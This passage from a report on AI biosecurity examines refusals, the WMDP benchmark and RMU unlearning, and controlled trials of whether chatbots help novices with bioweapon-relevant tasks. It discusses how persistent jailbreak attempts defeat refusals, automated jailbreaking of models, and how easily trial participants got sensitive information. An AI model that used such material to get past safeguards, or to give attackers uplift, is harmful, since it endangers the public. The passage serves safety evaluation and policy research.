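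Finally, the calculation assumes that one correct answer is all the person needs. If a project needs ten separate answers and the person makes 100 attempts at each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.63¹⁰, or about 1%. This is the effect Anthropic hoped its filters would have. But persistence can overcome it, because 500 attempts at each answer raise the chance of getting all ten to about 94%.

Removal is attractive because its protection doesn't depend on how many times someone tries to get past the model's refusals. If the model has completely lost a piece of information and can't work it out from what remains, it can't reveal it, even if its refusals fail 100 times.

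Partial removal doesn't have this effect. Suppose it leaves the model giving the right answer only one time in ten when its refusal fails. The chance of success per attempt falls from 1% to 0.1%. Over 100 attempts the total chance is now about 10%, but over 1,000 attempts it is 63% again. Making the attacker try ten times as often is useful, but better refusals could have done the same. Unlike better refusals, though, partial removal also makes nine out of ten answers wrong, and a novice may not know which one to believe.

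Even completely removing hazardous knowledge from a chatbot does not stop it from looking up a paper containing it, or stop a user from pasting that paper into the conversation and asking for help with it.

### Public questions in place of private tests

Li and colleagues argued that the companies' own tests offered no guide to reducing the danger. Those tests were private, often manual, and covered a few specific routes to harm, so a model that does badly on them may still be able to help with other routes. University researchers also can't test new methods for removing knowledge on questions that only a company such as Anthropic has seen.

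The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. It cost more than $200,000 to develop. Academics and technical consultants began with threat models, as Anthropic had, and wrote questions that an attacker might need to answer. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

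A public test of weapons knowledge could teach people the very thing it tests for. To avoid this, the team sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard and gave each a colour:

- Green knowledge is general biology or general computer security, which a model should keep.
- Yellow knowledge is more specialised and closer to misuse, such as expert-level virology or the skills that lead up to finding flaws in software.
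- Red knowledge is directly dangerous, such as how to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid.

WMDP's questions cover only yellow knowledge. The team planned to remove the yellow knowledge from a model to get rid of the red.

The bookshop that wants to remove a murderer's name from its assistant could do something similar. It wants outsiders to check that the name is gone, but it can't print the name in a quiz, so the quiz covers other events in the last three chapters. A model with no knowledge of those chapters probably can't name the murderer, but it also can't discuss the boat chase in the second-to-last chapter, which is harmless and which some customers want to talk about.

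The team chose yellow questions that were close to red knowledge in one of three ways. Some concern a precursor, such as existing research on making pathogens more dangerous, which comes before designing new ones. Others lie near the boundary of a sensitive subject without crossing it. The rest, mostly in cybersecurity, concern one component of a weapon, which an attacker has to combine with others.

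The team dropped every question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts reviewed each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers checked the set against American export controls. The team kept 122 of the rejected biology questions as a private test.

A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, as Li and colleagues acknowledged, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

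The benchmark's first release, in March 2024, had 4,157 questions and a removal method called CUT, according to *The WMDP Benchmark* by the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that led the project. By the time Li and colleagues presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July, they had reduced the set to 3,668 questions and replaced CUT with a simpler method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU).

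### How the method scrambles a subject

Jang and colleagues had made a model forget a passage by training it to predict the passage badly. RMU instead disrupts the processing that comes before the prediction. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token and passes them to the next layer. RMU changes the model so that text on a hazardous subject produces meaningless activations partway through, which the later layers can't use.

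The team needed two collections of text, one to forget and one to retain. For biology, the forget set consisted of papers from PubMed, including those the experts had used to write the questions. For hacking, the team used documents from the code-sharing site GitHub, after another language model had screened them for relevance. The retain set was ordinary Wikipedia text.

RMU then adjusts the model to lower a loss with two parts:

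L = L(forget) + α × L(retain)

L(forget) = average of ‖M(t) − *c*·*u*‖² over tokens *t* in the forget set

L(retain) = average of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖² over tokens *t* in the retain set

Here M(t) is the list of activations that the changed model produces for a token t at one chosen layer, and M₀(t) is the original model's list for the same token and layer. The vector *u* is a random direction, fixed at the start, and *c* sets how far to push the activations in that direction. The weight α sets how much preserving everything else counts in training.

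Suppose the lists contain only two numbers, *u* is (0.6, 0.8) and *c* is 10. The target for hazardous text is then (6, 8). If the original model produces (1, 2) for a hazardous token, the forget loss starts at 5² + 6² = 61, and training moves the activations towards the target. If this also shifts a harmless token from (2, 1) to (3, 2), the retain loss rises from 0 to 2. With α at 1,200, the value the team used for its smallest model, the penalty is 2,400, so training quickly reverses the shift. In practice the lists contain thousands of numbers, which makes it much easier to change the activations for one subject without changing those for others.

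The method takes little compute. The team calculated the loss at a single layer, changed only that layer and the two before it, and tried run lengths from 150 to 500 updates.

CUT, the method that RMU replaced, was meant to push the model's activations towards those of a novice. The team found that it worked because it made the activations much larger, and that a random direction worked just as well. The resulting model is therefore more like one whose activations are overwhelmed by noise when virology comes up than one that was never trained on virology.

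### What the models lost

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open-weight models. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly before and after this treatment. The last three columns come from MMLU, the general exam-style test.

| Model | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | All of MMLU | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
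| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

Scores on hazardous subjects fell close to the 25% expected from guessing, while general knowledge scores fell by only one or two points. Yi-34B's score on a test of conversational fluency and helpfulness slipped only from 7.65 to 7.59. Earlier unlearning methods did much worse. The team tried three of them on Zephyr-7B, and with the one that removed the most biosecurity knowledge, the model still scored 43.8% on that subject, while its general knowledge score dropped to 51.2%.

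However, removal was incomplete. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions and picks at random on the rest, it scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. By this formula, Yi-34B could answer about 67% of the biosecurity questions before the treatment and about 8% afterwards. Some of that 8% may come from general biology that helps rule out wrong options. But the earlier calculation about refusals showed that a small remainder matters if an attacker can keep trying.

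The team also checked whether the knowledge remained in the model without showing up in its answers. It trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to pick out the correct option from the model's activations, but the probes did only slightly better than chance. An automated jailbreaking attack got the original Yi-34B to answer in fewer than 50 steps, but the treated model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours.

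These results are encouraging, but the attack used only one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The Center for AI Safety told general readers that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether". Li and colleagues were more cautious in the full paper, writing that because RMU changes only three layers, it perhaps "obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

Li and colleagues' own retraining experiment supports the cautious version. They applied RMU to a model, then retrained it on the hacking texts, and its cybersecurity score recovered. The texts could have taught the subject afresh, so the recovery doesn't prove that the model had kept the knowledge. Either way, retraining can restore the capability once a model's parameters are published, and Li and colleagues accepted that RMU does not protect open models against this. Later tests of removal explored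 the weakness in more depth.

This also complicates their case against data filtering. They objected that attackers could restore filtered information by fine-tuning the model, but fine-tuning can also restore what RMU removes. Unlearning's advantage is that it can be applied after fine-tuning. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model on its own servers can apply unlearning just before the model goes into use, whereas filtering happens once, before training.

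### How separable the dangerous part turned out to be

RMU lowered Yi-34B's college biology score only slightly, from 88.9% to 84.0%. But on MMLU's virology questions, which Li and colleagues describe as introductory, the model did no better than guessing. Virology is only one of MMLU's 57 subjects, so losing all of it hardly changes the average. A nursing student who asked the treated model how a virus spreads would notice a larger loss than the average suggests.

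Li and colleagues wrote that RMU "unlearns too much". They blamed the retain set, since Wikipedia text does little to indicate which virology to keep. They had prepared a retain set of general biology papers, but found that RMU worked better without it, because text too similar to the forget set restored some of the knowledge they wanted to remove. This is evidence that harmless and hazardous virology are hard to separate, at least with this method.

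The team did not try to remove chemistry, one of the benchmark's three subjects. It considered chemistry so entangled with ordinary science that the benefits of removal might not outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. When the team removed knowledge in the other two subjects, the model also lost neighbouring knowledge that the team wanted to keep.

The yellow questions also may not be a good proxy for the red knowledge. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on the 122 private questions as on the public ones, both before and after RMU, which suggests that removing the less sensitive knowledge also removes more sensitive knowledge. But the private questions were written by the same process and probably drew on similar papers, so they can't show what happens to dangerous knowledge of a different kind.

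*SHRED* (2026), which proposes another unlearning method, checked whether the forget set covers the questions as intended by searching it for long keywords from each correct answer. It found at least one keyword for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. The paper concludes that a substantial share of the questions depend on knowledge from outside the forget set.

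The keyword check is crude because it ignores words of fewer than seven characters, so it could easily miss an answer such as a number or a short command. Still, it raises a problem for anyone who hopes to remove a subject by listing the documents that teach it, since a model may have learned the same facts from a textbook or a forum. RMU lowered the cybersecurity scores anyway, presumably because it disrupts a whole subject area instead of deleting particular facts. That would also explain why it damaged so much knowledge of ordinary computer security.

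### The people who worked on both

Several of the benchmark's authors had taken part in the earlier tests. Dan Hendrycks, Steven Basart and Mantas Mazeika, all of the Center for AI Safety, had helped test GPT-4. Esvelt had conceived the MIT classroom exercise, and Anjali Gopal, Nathan Helm-Burger and Lennart Justen had worked with him on the Llama 2 exercise.

This shows how the red-team findings could have shaped the benchmark, but it doesn't prove that they did. OpenAI did not specify in its card who tested what. Gaulkin learned that some of the other testers specialised in chemical weapons and in verifying nuclear warheads, but none of those he contacted would describe their tests in detail. Hendrycks, Basart and Mazeika are machine-learning researchers, and may not have tested GPT-4 on biology at all.

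The idea of unlearning hazardous knowledge was also older than the GPT-4 tests. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 paper on unsolved safety problems by Hendrycks and others when they explain that a jailbroken model can't reveal what it has unlearned. That paper was written a year before OpenAI began recruiting its experts. Such ideas may therefore have influenced the tests, with OpenAI seeking out people who already worried about what models know.

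The link to MIT is easier to document. Li and colleagues cite the Llama 2 exercise as evidence that models might help people obtain pathogens. They do not cite the classroom paper, even though Esvelt and his students had proposed removing information from training data in that paper.

### The case for guarding the model instead

Someone can accept every finding of the 2023 red teams and still reject removing hazardous knowledge. If a model has such knowledge and its refusals sometimes fail, the developer can add more safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers and monitoring, as OpenAI and Anthropic both chose to do.

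Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, told a Senate forum that his biosecurity firm, which tested models for both companies, had been helping developers since February with red-teaming, repeatable tests, controlled experiments and biosecurity policies.

Even the MIT group accepted much of this reasoning for closed models. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal and colleagues wrote that well-aligned models "should remain safe" as long as people reach them only through an interface the developer can monitor, update and protect against tampering. They saw publishing the weights as the main danger.

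The arithmetic gives this position some support. If a classifier catches 95% of the dangerous answers that get through from the model whose refusals hold 99% of the time, the chance of success per attempt falls from 1% to 0.05%, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts falls from 63% to about 5%. This may be too optimistic, because it assumes that a wording that defeats the refusals is no more likely than others to get past the classifier. But the developer can retrain a classifier when it fails, and the model keeps all its knowledge of virology.

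In a closed model, removing hazardous knowledge still works when every outer defence has failed, including against a jailbreak that nobody has noticed. An open model has no outer defences, so removal is one of the few options left, but RMU was weakest on open models. As the first serious attempt at unlearning hazardous knowledge, RMU therefore suited companies that already had other defences better than those that did not.

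The two approaches are compatible. Li and colleagues presented unlearning as one part of a larger solution, and Soice and colleagues suggested that developers could use filtered data and constitutional AI together. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include the leading developers. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) treats measures in wider society as a necessary complement to any technical safeguards.

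These safeguards work only if developers adopt them. Ian Stewart of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies told Gaulkin in 2023 that he worried most about other companies releasing models without OpenAI's protections. Li and colleagues published their questions, code and models, so other developers can copy one of these safeguards for free.

The most important objection to removal is that defenders need the same knowledge as attackers. A security engineer has to understand how intruders break in, and a vaccine researcher has to understand what makes a virus spread. Li and colleagues agreed, and thought the problem was most serious in cybersecurity. They tried to limit the harm by choosing questions about mainly offensive knowledge and leaving out defensive subjects such as laboratory safety, but this wasn't enough to prevent the drop in computer security scores.

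They also proposed structured access, in which a company would offer the public a model with the hazardous knowledge removed and offer the original to approved users such as virologists, security professionals and red-teamers. OpenAI had already done something similar when it gave its testers versions of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards. The company would have to verify who its customers are and what they intend, much as a bank does.

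This would spare many defenders, but it loses part of the benefit of removal. The company still has an intact model on its servers, which someone could steal, and an approved user could misuse it or lend out an account. The approval process would also favour people at established institutions. A virologist at a large university could probably get approval within days, while a student, a small-town doctor or a volunteer open-source maintainer might never apply, and would have to use a model with less knowledge of the threats they face.

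## Controlled tests of whether chatbots help people with biology, 2024 to 2026

The case for removing hazardous knowledge depends on the assumption that this knowledge would help someone who wanted to do harm. Neither the developers' reports of 2023 nor the two MIT exercises had tested this with a control group, but several teams did so from January 2024 onward. The chatbots of 2023 made little measurable difference to their users, while those of mid-2025 helped novices a great deal with written tasks but much less with laboratory work.

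### What a control group adds

An expert red-teamer can tell whether a model's answer is correct, but not how far a novice would have got without the model. A controlled trial estimates this by giving people the same task and letting only some of them use the model. Assigning people at random makes the groups roughly equal in skill, patience and prior knowledge, so a large difference in the groups' results probably comes from the model.

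Suppose 20 people try to restore old motorcycle engines. Ten have only the internet, and two of them succeed. The other ten can also ask a chatbot, and four of them succeed. The uplift is 20 percentage points (40% − 20%), or twofold as a ratio (40% / 20%). A ratio can make a small effect sound large, since a rise from 1% to 2% is also a twofold uplift.

This result could easily be luck. If the chatbot made no difference and the same six people would have succeeded anyway, random assignment would put at least four of them in the chatbot group 31% of the time. This probability is the p-value, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%. With 100 people in each group and the same success rates, the p-value would be about 0.2%. A trial of 20 people can easily fail to detect that a chatbot doubles their chances of success, so a non-significant result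 would not show that the chatbot has no effect.

### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. Gryphon Scientific wrote five research tasks, one for each stage from the initial idea to the release of a biological agent. Each task concerned a different agent, so that nobody would learn a complete method. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4.

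GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 points for the students. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 points. None of these differences was statistically significant. OpenAI also found no time savings, although red-teamers in 2023 had reported saving hours in some cases. The tasks took only 20 to 30 minutes each, so the study could not have detected savings that large.

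The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, while the students used the standard version and spent a lot of time trying to get around its safeguards. The experts' larger gain may therefore come from their skill in asking questions, the lack of refusals, or both.

Whether the gains were significant depends partly on the statistical method. Five measures, five tasks and two groups of people make 50 possible comparisons. Even if GPT-4 had no effect, two or three of them would probably be significant at the 5% level by chance. OpenAI therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.1% for 50 comparisons. It acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only that measure and so made no correction.

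Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics objected to the correction. Their objection was reasonable, because the correction guards against false alarms, and OpenAI itself wrote that missing a real danger could be much worse. But a researcher who picks a favourable measure after seeing the data can make almost any trial look positive. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by naming total accuracy as its main measure in advance.

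Walsh also criticised the scoring. Participants who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, even correct ones, so they could score about as badly as someone who had found nothing. OpenAI reasoned that failing a basic step would prevent success later. This scoring makes sense for measuring danger, but it hides some of what participants learned from the model.

OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous material its participants found without GPT-4. Because bioterrorism is rare even though this material is available, OpenAI suggested that laboratory access and expertise are more likely to be the bottleneck. The material's availability weakens the case for removing knowledge from models more than the non-significant scores do, because deleting a document from the training data protects very little if a novice can find it with a quick search.

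### RAND's planning teams

RAND, an American research institute, tested teams instead of individuals. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, asked twelve teams of three to plan a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and the other two also had chatbots, each a different one. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. RAND wanted each team to include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone used to chatbots.

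Experts in biology and security scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility. RAND combined the two scores with a geometric mean, √(biological × operational), because an attack needs both. A plan that scored 9 for operations but 1 for biology would get 3 overall, rather than the 5 an ordinary average would give.

The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 points and the chatbot teams averaged 3.30, a difference of 0.22 (p = 0.64). Teams using one chatbot scored 0.12 points above the internet-only teams, and teams using the other scored 0.56 points below them. None of the twelve plans was good enough to carry out.

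Twelve teams were too few to support Mouton and colleagues' firm conclusion that the chatbots of summer 2023 could not help plan such an attack. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval (a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of about −1.2 to +0.8 points. At the upper end, a chatbot would have improved the average plan by more than a fifth. The four internet-only teams differed by as much as 1.33 points, six times the difference RAND was trying to interpret.

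One of the chatbots refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web. Because the study measured the effects of refusals and knowledge together, it gives some evidence that the product was of little use to an attacker, but much less evidence about what knowledge the model contained.

RAND added three teams to the exercise. Two had little experience of biology or chatbots, and their plans scored 2.12 and 1.25, among the three lowest. The third, made up of people skilled in jailbreaking, scored 5.24, the highest of all. Its success seems to have had little to do with the chatbot, since RAND credited the biological part of the plan to diligent reading of published research. The score may also be inflated, because the experts did not formally discuss this plan, and such discussions lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

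### Troubleshooting questions that virologists get wrong

By 2025 models were much better at biology. That year SecureBio published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in virology experiments. A question might describe a procedure and show an image of a failed result, and the model has to explain what went wrong. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the best model at the time outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions within their own specialities.

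The experts averaged only 22.1%, largely because the scoring is strict. Each question lists several statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for selecting all the true ones and none of the false ones. If a question has five statements and a virologist has an independent 75% chance of judging each one correctly, the chance of getting the whole question right is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. A model with a 90% chance on each statement would score 59%. A moderate advantage on each statement can therefore produce a large lead on the test.

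Scores have kept rising. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 already called the test saturated because an earlier Claude model had outscored the experts. Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, scored 57.4%, according to *Section 2*, a summary of its system card.

The test is relevant to tacit knowledge because advice on a failed experiment is a good example of what Sandbrink called weak tacit knowledge. Models evidently have a lot of it, so the old assumption that chatbots can only repeat textbooks is wrong. But the test doesn't include novices. An expert writes each question, using the right technical terms and selecting the relevant details, whereas a beginner may not know which details matter.

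SecureBio also left explicitly hazardous material out of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which includes results on the text-only questions, therefore treats the test as a measure of knowledge, not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. *ABC-Bench* (2026) addresses part of this gap by giving AI agents tasks that combine biology with software. Leading models matched or exceeded experts on these tasks. In one laboratory check, a model wrote and ran instructions that a liquid-handling robot used to assemble DNA.

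### Planning with Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4 resembled RAND's study but produced a very different result. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had the internet, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte, which bought Gryphon Scientific in 2024, graded the plans.

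The control group averaged 25%, people with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and people with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. The Opus 4 average was 38 percentage points above the control group's, or 2.53 times as high. The ratio for Sonnet 4 was 1.70, though Anthropic had tested an earlier and probably weaker version of that model. Every participant still made at least one critical error that would have made the plan fail.

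Such small groups make the exact ratio uncertain. Anthropic reported the scores for the control group and the Opus 4 group with a spread of plus or minus 13 points each. If this is the standard deviation among about nine people, the 38-point difference between the groups is roughly six standard errors and almost certainly not luck. If it is the standard error of each average, the difference is only about two standard errors.

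Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that one of 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below the lower limit, but close enough that Anthropic did not rule out the danger and released the model under stricter safeguards. The trial could not have reached the upper limit, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4 times.

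Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents the result as an important update to RAND's. Better models are a likely reason for the change, but RAND's test conditions may also have contributed. Its teams had to deal with refusals, had weeks to search the literature and usually included someone who knew biology, all of which would shrink a chatbot's advantage.

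Few developers had published comparable evidence. In a comparison of seven companies, the Future of Life Institute listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic, though OpenAI had run its GPT-4 trial in 2024.

Anthropic ran two more trials for Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic scenarios. In the protocol trial, participants made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5 (*Section 2*). Nobody produced a complete protocol. Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor, which suggests that differences of about one error may be noise. In the catastrophic scenarios trial, graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model.

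By June 2026 Anthropic believed that another model, Mythos 5, could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, urged the company to run larger tests with people and to commission independent assessments. The request is reasonable, since Anthropic's judgement now goes far beyond what tests with groups of ten people writing plans can establish.

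### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, at Scale AI, SecureBio and several universities, tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between working with and without chatbots. Another 47, who could program, mostly did one coding task each, either with or without chatbots. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. People working with chatbots could consult several leading models and compare the answers.

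Novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Unlike the trials of early 2024, this trial clearly rules out zero effect. The team had scores from experts working without chatbots on four task sets, and the assisted novices beat the experts on three of them.

The ratio is large partly because some questions are hard. When a question requires five correct judgements at once, novices without help score close to zero, so a modest absolute gain becomes a large multiple. A rise from 5% to 21% would be about a fourfold uplift, but novices would still be wrong about four times out of five. The participants also knew which condition they were in, which may have affected how hard they tried.

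Models working alone often did better than novices using them. The novices must therefore have ignored or spoiled some good answers, and a more skilled user would probably gain more. Safeguards hindered few participants, since 89.6% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

None of these trials required laboratory work. Anthropic had run a small laboratory pilot in 2024, in which eight people carried out basic procedures. It saw no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without Claude, so there was little room for the model to help. In July 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory began assessing how GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks, according to *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024).

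The nonprofit Active Site ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

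The tasks modelled the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a virus of a kind used in gene therapy, and measure RNA. Hong and colleagues gave them goals but no protocols, and had them pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The researchers chose their main measure in advance and assessed the samples without knowing which group they came from.

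The main measure was success in all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with chatbots succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%; p = 0.759).

Hong and colleagues had planned for higher success rates, about 40% with chatbots and 19% without, so the trial had much less statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) than they intended. They calculated that it would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from chatbots cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of how models refuse dangerous biology requests, also notes that the many failures in both groups limited the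 trial's power.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the chatbot group, 68.8% of people grew cells, against 55.3% in the internet group (p = 0.059). The chatbot group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the chatbot group than of the internet group reached the step.

A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after finding that few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the main result. It still makes a very large average effect unlikely for the models and users in the trial.

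Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, presumably because videos show what healthy cells look like and how to hold the equipment. Over the eight weeks, people with chatbots became less convinced that the chatbots were helping, while people without them became more convinced that chatbots would have helped. Those who used chatbots more did no better at growing cells.

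*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, infers that uplift may be much greater for digital work than for physical work. The two 2026 trials support this, but they also differed in their tasks, participants and scoring, so the ratios of 4.16 and 1.4 are not directly comparable.

### Unskilled hands or bad advice

MITRE (2024), an American research organisation, raised the familiar objection that most people would lack the tacit knowledge, equipment and materials to use AI in biotechnology. Peppin and colleagues criticised researchers more broadly for testing only one early stage of an attack. An attacker has to find information, make the agent, test it and release it. In 2024, Peppin and colleagues knew of no experiment that linked better information to success in the later stages.

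Peppin and colleagues were right about the gap in the research. But they also concluded, largely from the OpenAI and RAND trials, that the available evidence "suggests" chatbots did not meaningfully increase the risk. Those trials were too small to rule out a useful effect, so it would have been safer to say only that nobody had demonstrated one.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), writing for SecureBio in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that someone can learn manual techniques such as pipetting and sterile work in days with supervision or weeks without, but that learning to diagnose a failure no manual describes takes years. They contend that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills, and they point to the thousands of high-school and university students who learn them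 for an annual biology competition.

The Active Site trial supports them on the basic skills. More than half of the participants who had only the internet learned to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult. But about 95% of all participants failed to complete the three central tasks, even in a fully equipped laboratory. Students in a competition also have teachers and teammates, whom a lone attacker would lack. The claim about the simplest route is harder to assess, because the evidence for it would be hazardous.

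In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND searched the trial's chat logs and laboratory notebooks for the cause of the failures. They concentrated on the DNA assembly task. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, which is a purely computational problem.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people in the chatbot group had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. With 12 successes, that is a success rate of 41%. The original analysis had counted all 56 people who requested the right pieces, though many of them had requested several pieces and later used the wrong ones. That gave a success rate of 21%, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle.

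The chatbots had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, and they handle badly worded questions better. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore expect that a new trial could find more uplift. This is plausible, but 17 of the 29 people who chose correctly still failed. Those 29 may also have been more careful than the other participants. If so, better advice would help the others less than the 41% success rate among the 29 suggests.

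Other evidence suggests that models can now improve laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 proposed changes that made a DNA cloning procedure 79 times as efficient, which goes well beyond reciting a published protocol. The result doesn't show that a novice could have obtained these changes or carried them out.

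### What removing papers would have changed

The trials measured different things, and removing hazardous text from a model would affect some of them much more than others.

| Study | What it measured | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Recall and troubleshooting on written questions | Models against experts |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Finding and writing down information | Internet with or without GPT-4 |
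| Mouton and colleagues | Planning in teams | Internet with or without a chatbot |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Planning | Internet with or without Claude |
| Zhang and colleagues | Written and computational problem-solving | Internet with or without several chatbots |
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory work | Internet with or without several chatbots |

Removing hazardous knowledge would almost certainly lower models' scores on tests of recall. RMU, the unlearning method of Li and colleagues, had already brought models' scores on WMDP's biology questions close to chance. Lower scores would be reassuring only if people depend on the model for the missing facts, but participants in OpenAI's study found many such facts online.

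The planning trials best support removing hazardous knowledge, because plans are written information and Claude Opus 4 greatly improved them. But the model may have helped by supplying facts, by finding them online or by organising what people had already found. Anthropic's participants could use Claude's research tool, so a version of Claude without the facts could have looked some of them up. The system card also describes the training data for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in the same way, yet people with Opus 4 scored 21 points higher than those with Sonnet 4. This suggests that general ability matters as well as the data, though a stronger model may also retain more of its training data.

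Removing hazardous knowledge would have changed very little in the laboratory, because growing cells and assembling DNA are ordinary techniques that a model can learn from harmless papers. Removal might matter more for the steps specific to a dangerous pathogen, but researchers can't safely ask novices to attempt those.

None of these trials compared an ordinary model with a copy that lacked the hazardous knowledge. A direct test would randomly assign novices to the internet alone, the internet with the ordinary model, or the internet with the altered copy, and give all of them a harmless task that depends on a small body of specialist papers. The difference in success between the two chatbot groups would measure how much protection comes from removing the knowledge. If 40% of people succeeded with the ordinary model and 30% with the altered one, the trial would need about 350 people in each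 group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, more than four times as many as Active Site had.

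## What developers did about hazardous knowledge, 2024 to 2026

While researchers were testing whether chatbots help people with biology, some developers began to remove hazardous knowledge from their training data. OpenAI did so for GPT-4o in 2024 and for two open-weight models in 2025, Anthropic tried it in an experiment, and the Chinese company Moonshot cut hacking material from a model in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic still rely mainly on refusals, classifiers and monitoring for the models that run on their own servers.

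### Weapons material joins the filter list

When OpenAI described GPT-4's pretraining filters in March 2023, it mentioned erotic text and personal information but not weapons. In the *GPT-4o System Card* of August 2024, it listed child sexual abuse material, hateful content, violence and CBRN among the content it filtered out. It filtered the data with safety classifiers and its Moderation API, an automated tool for flagging harmful text.

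OpenAI called this filtering an additional layer of defence. It wrote that most effective testing and safeguards come after pretraining, because filtering alone "cannot address nuanced and context-specific harms". This is a good argument about insults, which can be abusive in one conversation and quoted as evidence in another. It is weaker for instructions for making a weapon, which are dangerous in almost any context. Much of virology lies in between, since the same paper can help both a vaccine researcher and an attacker.

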